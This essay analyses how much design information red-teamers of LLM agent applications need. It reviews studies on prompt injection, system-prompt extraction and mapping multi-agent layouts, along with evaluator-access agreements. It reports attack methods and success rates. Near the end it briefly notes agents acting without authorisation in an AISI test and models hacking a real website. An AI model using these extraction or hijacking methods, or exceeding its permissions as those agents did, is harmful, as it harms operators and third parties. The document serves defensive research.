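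The problem may lie more with current methods than with the weights themselves. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-based attacks unreliable for language models, although one of theirs succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a jailbreak defence. An attack that learned only from the defended model's responses and scores reached 98%.

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights might optimise attacks on another model instead. Khan and colleagues found that attacks optimised on Llama 2 7B worked nearly as well on two other small open models, with success rates of 71% and 68% compared with 74% on Llama 2. In the 2026 assessment, attacks optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the shop's model is closely related to an open one, telling testers its exact name and version could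 therefore matter more than it did in the experiments with names in the attack text.

The shop can test whether a review can trigger a refund almost as well without the model's weights. The weights are still useful for other purposes, such as finding out what a model can do after someone has trained away its refusals.

### Whether a briefing can narrow the search

Testers who receive a design may concentrate on the parts that look dangerous and neglect the rest. The 2026 assessment provides some indirect evidence for this. Against GPT-5, attacks written for one known task had an average success rate of 4.5%, and attacks written for many tasks had one of 4.7%. But the general attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations of user's task and attacker's goal, compared with about 14% for the specific attacks, which succeeded more reliably on the combinations where they worked.

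An attacker who needs only one way in may do better with a reliable attack on a few tasks. The general attacks had about twice the coverage, which is more useful to a red team trying to find as many weaknesses as possible. Human testers may behave differently from a search program because they get bored, follow hunches and share ideas.

A briefing can also mislead. In the 2024 experiment with names, a wrong name halved the success rate. If the shop gave its red team an old system prompt, the testers might write attacks around a rule that no longer exists and take the attacks' failure as a sign of safety. They can reduce this risk by also trying each important attack without the details from the briefing.

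Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend that AI companies give human red-teamers the details of any defences. Their results support this for a defence such as MELON, where the uninformed search missed about one in five of the attacks that the informed search found. The shop could keep the benefit and reduce the narrowing by sharing the design details but withholding its own list of suspected weak points until the testers have made theirs. It could also ask some testers to start from the courier's tool description and others from the reviews, so that they don't all spend the week on the refund tool.

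### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared similar testers attacking the same complete application with and without knowledge of its design. The MELON experiment comes closest, but it varied only knowledge of one defence in a simulated workplace. The tests with names varied only two words. In CAISI's experiment, the attackers learned about the model, and in *Agents Under Siege*, every attack travelled through a network the researchers had already mapped.

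A fair experiment would randomly assign testers to receive the design or not, then give both groups the same time, number of attempts and view of the results. If only the informed group could see tool calls, the experiment would again fail to separate the effect of knowing the design from the effect of getting more feedback. The uninformed group would also have to choose where to attack, because finding entry points is one of the main tasks a design should make easier. The researchers would need to measure the success rate, the number of different weaknesses found and the harm each could do.

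Such experiments may be rare because they take so much skilled work. Suppose that 30% of uninformed testers and 60% of informed ones would find a particular weakness in a week. Researchers would need about 40 testers in each group, or 80 weeks of work in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference by the usual statistical standard. Testing for several weaknesses at once would help, but a good tester tends to find many of them, so the results would not be independent.

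Automated red teams could make the comparison much cheaper. A program can attack the shop with information about the design, then start again without it and, unlike a person, have no memory of the first attempt. Researchers could add one fact at a time, such as the list of tools, the system prompts or the filter's instructions, and see which changes the result. They should test both weak and strong attacking models, because information about the task helped GPT-5 mini much more than it helped GPT-5.

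## Whether outsiders can work out the design for themselves

Keeping a design from testers achieves little if an attacker can look it up or get it by questioning the application.

An approximate copy of the prompt is enough for an attacker. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines leakage as the reconstruction of protected instructions word for word, nearly word for word or in equivalent meaning, through one or more queries. "Small refunds don't need staff approval" would be almost as useful to an attacker as the exact sentence in the shop's prompt. This makes leaks harder to measure, because researchers have to decide how closely a reconstruction must match the original to count as a leak.

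### Designs that are already public

Some developers publish their designs. xAI has released the system prompt of its Grok assistant, and anyone can read the prompts of two coding assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in their open-source code. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have also recovered prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by decompiling the software that users install. In their official documentation, OpenAI describes GPT-5's router and Anthropic describes the fallback model for Fable 5.

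Many multi-agent applications run on open-source frameworks such as CrewAI. Outsiders can read the framework's code to learn how agents exchange messages, but the code doesn't include the prompts a particular developer wrote.

Other designs are public against their developers' wishes. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that online collections hold the extracted system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including details of their tools. Once somebody has posted a prompt, later attackers don't have to extract it. People may not bother to extract and post a small shop's prompt, but they probably will for a popular product.

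### Extracting system prompts

In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that an automated agent had extracted system prompts from all 41 commercial models it questioned. It had up to 20 attempts per model, and a single direct request was enough for 33 of them. The researchers usually had no original prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if the answers to repeated and varied questions had an average similarity in meaning of at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

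They checked this method wherever they could find the real text:

- For Grok, the extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the published one.
- For a part of Claude Code that explores files, the similarity to the decompiled prompt was 0.94.
- For Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the similarities to the source code were 0.87 and 0.67.
- In tests with prompts known to the researchers, agreement between attempts had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the original.

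These are good reasons to believe the method can recover real instructions, but weaker evidence that it did so for all 41 models. Only Grok output the actual text of its instructions. About 29% of the extractions contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model could learn to give that kind of description in training, without having any system prompt. Eleven of the models also named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, so a consistent answer can still be false.

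Zoppi Serpa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a random 16-character code in the system prompt, instructing the model to protect it, and counting only exact copies. An AI agent, which a researcher steered for much of the campaign, got the code from 296 of 363 models in a commercial catalogue. Another 17 were unsuitable for the test or unavailable. The remaining 50 did not reveal the code, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Late in the campaign, about 2,700 conversations, mainly with models that had not yet revealed their codes, produced only one more code.

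The shop's risk therefore depends heavily on which model it uses. If it runs on an older or cheaper model, it should assume that a customer can extract its prompt. The newest models are much better at keeping a specific string secret, at least against this attacker, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would also refuse to describe the rules around it.

Real applications can also be harder to question than a plain chat. Their prompts may run to thousands of words, and users may see only a finished action or a processed answer. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It measured the share of the prompt's key terms, such as operation names and limits on behaviour, that each attack recovered. Five older attacks recovered none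 in 24 of 30 tests. The researchers' own attack recovered 77% for one agent but 4% to 35% for the other five.

Li and colleagues also tried adding an instruction not to disclose the prompt. In a chatbot, this cut their attack's recovery of key terms from 50% to 15%, although they had not adapted the attack to the defence. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar instruction nearly useless because it lowered average similarity by only 6%. The two results may be compatible, since similarity in Li and colleagues' test fell only from 81% to 73% even though most of the key terms disappeared. One older attack scored 74% for similarity on a phone agent without recovering any key terms, so a high score can evidently mean that the attacker has learned little more than what kind of assistant it is. The two studies calculated similarity with different software, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

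### Finding the agents and the links between them

An application with several agents has more to hide, and most of it is further from the user. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *MASLeak*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference of 2026, attacked such applications through the public interface alone. Their attacker knew only the application's general purpose, sent requests as a user would, and read the final reply. An earlier version of the paper, *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), breaks the chance of learning something from a particular agent into three parts:

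P(extraction) = P(the request reaches the agent) × P(the agent discloses the information) × P(the information survives to the final reply)

Suppose a request reaches the shop's payments agent 90% of the time, the agent discloses its prompt in half of those cases, and the returns agent leaves the disclosed text in its reply 10% of the time. The attack then works in 4.5% of attempts, even though it is quite easy to get the payments agent to disclose its prompt.

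The researchers generated 810 applications for software, finance and medicine, with three to six agents each. They report average success of 87% for system prompts and task instructions and 92% for the architecture. The 87% matches the average similarity score with GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models they used. Stricter measures give lower figures for some parts of the design:

| What the attacker wanted | How the researchers measured it | Range across the four models |
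|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Similarity in meaning | 72–85% |
| System prompts | Complete text recovered | 52–72% |
| Task instructions | Similarity in meaning | 73–89% |
| Task instructions | Complete text recovered | 60–80% |
| Tools | Correct tool identified | 35–71% |
| Number of agents | Score that penalises missed and invented agents | 94–99% |
| Links between agents | Similarity to the real layout | 87–90% |

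Recovering more than half of the system prompts in full is still a serious leak. Low scores mostly came from attempts that failed outright, and successful attempts usually produced accurate information. However, 90% similarity for the links doesn't mean the attacker reconstructed 90% of the layouts perfectly.

The attack did about as well on 20 applications on two real platforms, CrewAI and Coze, but Wang, Wang and colleagues had deployed all 20 themselves. They ran ten published CrewAI designs on their own machines, and recruited PhD students designed the ten for Coze. This let them check the answers without attacking strangers' products, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work against a company trying to stop it. The models also date from 2024.

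*CIA* (Communication Inference Attack; Wu, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) focuses on the links between agents. Its attacker also sees only final replies, and infers which agents talk to each other from similarities in what they wrote. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every real link above every absent one scores 1, the attack averaged 0.87 and scored 0.99 at best.

That highest score came from applications with about three agents and three links on average. If messages flow in only one direction, three agents can have at most three links, so nearly every possible link existed and there was little to work out except the order. The results for larger groups of six or seven agents are more informative. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, well above chance, but an attacker's map would still contain errors. The attack also recovered about 90% of the agents' intermediate answers.

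Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Weaver* that earlier attacks on the links, including MASLeak, are impractical because the attacker has to control the agent that starts the work, and asks for agents' identities so openly that a simple keyword filter can stop the attack. In their test, such a filter reduced MASLeak's accuracy to almost zero.

The objection about control makes sense for a project where several organisations run agents together and an outsider can't submit tasks, but it doesn't apply to the shop, where any customer can send the first message. The filter result is more important because it suggests that a defence that needs few resources can stop a published attack. But nobody revised MASLeak to get past the filter, and Nasr and colleagues' experiments show how misleading a test with a fixed attack can be. The filter test also covered only the links, not the prompts.

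WebWeaver, the alternative that Xiong and colleagues propose, identifies agents by how they write. In groups using small open models, it found the links between agents with few errors, scoring 0.87 to 1.00 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented links. When the attacker only listened, the score was about 0.8. But the attacker must already control one agent inside the application, know which agents take part, and have training conversations from another system. A courier company whose own agent exchanged messages with a shop's agents might be in that position. An ordinary customer would not, so these results are little evidence of what outsiders can learn.

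### What stays hidden

Commercial applications differ from the test ones in ways that can help the defender. MASLeak needs disclosed text to pass from agent to agent. If the shop's payments agent could return only "paid" or "refused", its prompt could not reach the customer, even if its model disclosed it. Having more agents offers less protection. MASLeak became somewhat less successful as the number of agents rose from three to six, but most of its scores stayed above 60%.

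An operator might also notice the queries that extraction requires. Li and colleagues point out that some automated attacks send bursts of requests, which makes them easier to detect and limit. Watching for bursts is a better defence against someone who needs thousands of attempts than against MASLeak, which needed fewer than ten queries on average. Two existing detectors missed 82% and 72% of MASLeak's attacks. Unlike a general-purpose detector, the shop knows its own prompts and can use ordinary code to search replies for passages from them, though this would miss good paraphrases.

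The most reliable protection is to keep information out of the model's input, because a model can't repeat a prompt or setting it never received. A filter's threshold is usually a number in the application's code, and a list of unfixed weaknesses belongs in the security team's files. Neither will leak through the chat unless someone puts it in a prompt or in documents the assistant can search. Developers do sometimes give the model this kind of information. Zheng and colleagues found descriptions of content filters and rules against jailbreaks in the prompts they extracted from coding and search assistants.

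Outsiders can infer part of what the prompt omits from how the application behaves. A customer may notice that a £40 refund arrives at once and a £60 refund takes a day. They could guess that staff check larger payments, but they wouldn't learn the exact limit or whether there are exceptions. Similarly, blocked messages reveal something about a filter, but not how close an accepted message came to being blocked.

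For an application like the shop's, the evidence supports roughly this division:

| Part of the design | Can the shop expect to keep it secret? |
|---|---|
| Open-source framework and published documentation | No |
| General content of the customer-facing agent's prompt | No, because a rough description is often easy to get |
| Exact wording of prompts | Sometimes, with a recent model, long prompts and restricted output |
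| Number of agents and their links | Probably not if agents pass free text to each other; more likely if code restricts their messages |
| Tools | Partly; customers can see what many tools do, but not all their names and settings |
| Permissions and limits in code | Partly; their effects are visible, but exact rules and exceptions may not be |
| Filter thresholds | Often, although an attacker can learn which messages get through |
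| Known but unfixed weaknesses | Yes, until somebody else discovers them |

The shop would therefore protect little by withholding the general content of its prompts from a red team. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret. The shop has more reason to withhold a list of unfixed weaknesses, because a thief who obtained it could learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take months to find.

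## What developers have disclosed to evaluators, and under what protections

In 2025 Anthropic shared records of weaknesses in its safeguards with some outside testers from two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Developers have more reason to withhold known weaknesses than any other part of a design. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with both institutes, and both accounts are unusually specific about what the testers received.

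### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can use websites and other software on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had access to it before the release, which helped its team understand the architecture. The team later attacked the released product.

The team found two conventional security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws because of the product's other protections. Then the team combined the flaws with agent hijacking and got past those protections. The full attack worked about half the time, though OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on. OpenAI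 fixed the problem within one business day.

Testing the parts separately would probably have missed this attack. A conventional security team might have given the flaws low priority, and a test of the model alone would have had no logged-in user to impersonate. CAISI's team had experts in both conventional security and agent hijacking and knew enough about the product to connect the two.

The case is weaker evidence for giving testers design documents. OpenAI doesn't mention giving CAISI any, and the team seems to have learned the architecture mainly by using the product early. Early access may have saved a lot of work, since the researchers who found EchoLeak first spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. But the products and teams were too different to estimate from this comparison how much work it saved.

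### Inside the safeguards

The institutes' other projects dealt with safeguards against misuse. In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers received a good deal more than the public did:

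| | From OpenAI, to AISI | From Anthropic, to CAISI and AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Non-public prototypes | Prototypes before release, then later versions |
| Models | Versions with some of the usual restrictions removed | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Design information | Details of the safeguards; internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard architecture, documented weaknesses, internal reports and detailed content policy |
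| Feedback during attacks | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | The classifiers' scores |

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some with engineering fixes, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining its classifiers. AISI then attacked the improved version. Testing the complete product was especially useful because AISI found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Tests of the classifiers alone could have missed these errors.

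Anthropic's testers found several ways to disguise harmful content from the classifiers. Their discoveries included a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that jailbreak.

Anthropic thinks the documents helped the testers choose promising areas to search. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that this helped its evaluations. But both companies had reasons to present the work as a success, and neither describes a similar team that attacked the same safeguards without the information. The testers also had altered models, live feedback and regular contact with the developers' engineers, any of which could explain some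 of the findings.

OpenAI says that some of the failures would be much harder for malicious users to find without AISI's access and expertise. If so, the access was useful, but those failures were also less urgent than they might look. Because the statement doesn't separate access from expertise, it is unclear whether equally skilled outsiders would have found the same failures.

OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts while AISI was testing. This gave AISI an advantage over outside attackers, but a developer can roughly correct for it if testers count the warnings they trigger. For example, if developing an attack triggers 300 warnings and the operator normally bans an account after ten, an outsider would need about 30 accounts, while a tester with bans switched off needs one. The count therefore helps the developer judge how difficult the attack would be under normal conditions.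 OpenAI reports that universal jailbreaks found late in the project took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development, so its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker.

Turning off a safeguard can change the results much more than that. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The public doesn't get the models under those conditions, so nobody should expect the same 8% rate in customers' sessions. If the shop lets testers turn off its filters to study the returns agent, it should repeat the successful attacks with the filters on before it estimates its risk.

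Other companies have since made similar arrangements. AISI announced closer work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have lacked a common way to describe how much access a test involved. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose one. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time available, and combine these into three levels:

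| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: testers send queries, including to versions that don't refuse | Grey-box: testers can also train the model further and see the probabilities of its possible next words | White-box: testers can also see and change its internal workings |
| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
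| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think leading companies can already offer Level 2, and they cite the information OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025 as an example. Evaluators often had much less time than Charnock and colleagues recommend. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

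In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described Level 3 as experimental and knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. That has started to change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Goodfire, will study the internals of OpenAI's models.

The scheme is meant for tests of what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack. But one of its categories, "deployment configurations", covers much of an application's architecture. For the shop assistant, its three degrees of disclosure would look roughly like this:

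| Disclosure | What Charnock and colleagues include | What the shop would share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | System prompt; what the model has permission and tools to do | Each agent's prompt, its list of tools and the £50 refund limit |
| Substantial | Non-public settings for connections to tools, data and other applications; settings used when the model runs | The courier's tool connection, the account that the retrieval layer uses, and how much randomness the models' answers contain |
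| Comprehensive | The design of the software that runs the agent, including how it builds prompts, manages the loop and filters outside sources | The order in which code assembles the model's input, how it screens reviews, and what the agents can send each other |

A tester with minimal disclosure could see that the payments agent has a refund tool, and could plan attacks on it. With substantial disclosure, the tester could also see whether the retrieval layer can read other customers' records. The tester would want comprehensive disclosure to work out whether a hostile review could reach the payments agent.

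These degrees of disclosure don't match how much a leak would harm the shop. The permissions count as minimal disclosure, yet a thief might find them and the £50 limit more useful than the order in which the code assembles a prompt. The ranking makes more sense for a company that has spent years improving its agent software, because competitors could learn a lot from comprehensive disclosure.

The shop couldn't offer Level 3 as a package either, because it rents its model and can't provide white-box access. But Charnock and colleagues let developers choose a different level for each kind of access, so the shop could combine black-box access to the model with comprehensive information about the software around it. Architecture-aware red-teaming often needs this combination, which has no level of its own.

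A promise of "Level 1 access" would also be too vague for a contract, because Charnock and colleagues classify some information inconsistently. They include filter architecture in Level 1 but elsewhere call it substantial disclosure. They list filter thresholds as substantial disclosure in one place and reserve them for Level 3 in another. The shop should name the documents and settings it will share.

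How much information is worth sharing depends partly on how long the test lasts. If reading about the shop's design takes a day, it uses a fifth of a five-day test but a twentieth of a 20-day one. Charnock and colleagues point out that information can partly make up for a short test by helping evaluators get started faster, but that evaluators with very little time may be unable to use much of it. Documents also can't replace access to the model, because even a tester who has its complete specification may find it very hard to discover a deliberately hidden behaviour by asking the model questions.

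### What disclosure costs

Charnock and colleagues say the main drawbacks of giving evaluators access are security risks and the work involved. Evaluators could leak or misuse a design, and those who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The developer's staff have to prepare and supervise the access and answer questions, and a long evaluation may delay a release.

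Sharing a design with testers increases the risk of a leak proportionally more when fewer people already know it. Suppose 40 of the shop's staff and contractors know the design, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 18%, and adding four equally careful testers raises it to 20%. If only three people had known the design, the same four testers would raise the chance from 1.5% to 3.4%. The increase in percentage points is similar, but the risk more than doubles.

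Testers may be more attractive targets than the shop's own staff, because a firm that tests many applications holds many designs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The incidents show that evaluators attract attackers, but not how often shared designs leak.

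### Protections for a shared design

Charnock and colleagues propose borrowing protections from other industries. Each has limits, which matter when a developer decides what to share:

| Protection | How the shop could use it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give the filter's thresholds only to testers who are attacking the filter | One of those testers could leak them |
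| Time limits | Close the testers' accounts when the test ends | Testers could keep copies, or simply remember what they read |
| Audit trails | Record who opens each document | A log may identify a leak but can't undo it |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Forbid testers to share the design or use it for another client | An outsider could steal it from an honest tester |

They also suggest secure file transfers, supervised rooms for reading documents, and interfaces that let evaluators run tests without holding the model's weights. They think these measures can probably make the risks manageable, mainly because auditors and inspectors in other industries rely on similar ones. Evidence of how well the measures have worked for AI companies would be useful, but the comparison is reasonable for something like the shop's design, which isn't much more sensitive than the documents an ordinary security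 tester sees.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of an auditing team, at the developer's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could analyse information too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary. The AI system would itself need testing, since auditors who can't see the original couldn't easily notice what the summary leaves out.

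Dividing information between testers can make a test worse. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined software flaws with agent hijacking. If one group had known only about the software and another only about the model, each might have dismissed its half of the attack. The shop could reduce this risk by letting at least one trusted tester see the whole design and having the groups discuss failed attacks as well as successful ones.

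The two sides also need to agree on how the test will run. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which OpenAI models mistakenly had internet access. The models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations for tests with internet access. A non-disclosure agreement wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem was what the models could reach. The shop could use invented customers and make sure its test copy can't send real payments or emails.

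### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed official rules on evaluators' access. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but CSET notes that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the EU's AI Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

Companies that sign the Code promise evaluation teams "adequate" access to the model, including its internal workings and written reasoning "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues shorten this to "appropriate" access. A glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the method is established best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. This definition leaves a lot of room for disagreement about a particular test, and Charnock and colleagues admit that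 their three levels are only one interpretation.

Some of the Code's promises are more specific:

- Evaluators should get information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- They should have enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.
- Outside evaluators must have suitable expertise and security, and must agree to protect confidential information if they need access to it.
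- A company may not store or analyse what outside evaluators type or receive during tests unless they expressly permit it.

The last of these protects evaluators from the developer. A developer that could read every test might train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying weakness.

A company doesn't have to use outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it searches early and finds no one qualified. In the second case, it has to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

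The Code also covers the software around a model, but only as far as the model's developer knows about it. Evaluators must test the model in conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools. The developer must also keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems and how those systems' software components feed into each other, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. But the company that trained the shop's model probably knows nothing about the payments agent, and the Code doesn't require the shop to brief a red team.

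AEF-1, a 2025 standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators need enough technical access to assess what they are testing. The standard also recommends giving them system prompts, training information, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. An evaluator could cite AEF-1 to support a request for the shop's prompts, and perhaps for its list of weaknesses, but the standard has no legal force.

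The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends supplementing companies' own assessments with outside ones "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims or supply missing expertise. This approach gives developers much more control over whether outsiders see anything.

Brundage and colleagues want a stricter system in which independent auditors use non-public information to check companies' safety and security claims. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level for advanced AI generally and the second-lowest soon for the leading developers, and they say the top two aren't feasible yet. Several co-authors work for organisations that already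 assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in the outcome.

They also argue that an audit should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. In a red-teaming report, the shop could list the versions of the models, prompts and tools that the testers attacked. If the courier company later rewrote its tool description, the shop would know which attacks to repeat.

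In the United States, evaluators' access still depends largely on voluntary agreements. In one of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would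 set no binding federal safety standards.

### Redactions and disputes in late 2026

Evaluators with deep access may not be able to publish everything they find. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

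METR's first results under these terms appeared in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

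METR had negotiated some protection for its readers. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was able to describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers of either document still have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they can't see, but they can tell where they are doing so. Testers of the shop could similarly publish the number and severity of their findings and state which details they have left out.

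OpenAI's November agreements also promise its four assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. The agreements put conditions on what the assessors can publish. Mowshowitz welcomes the access but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

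Mowshowitz quotes the terms that Apollo Research accepted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule could prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it could also delay or block a true finding that exists only in people's memories.

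A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI also centres on conversations with evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

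It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. But employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell evaluators less, and a non-disclosure agreement that binds only the evaluators doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Before the test begins, the shop could give its engineers a written list of subjects they may discuss with the red team and name someone who can quickly approve anything else.
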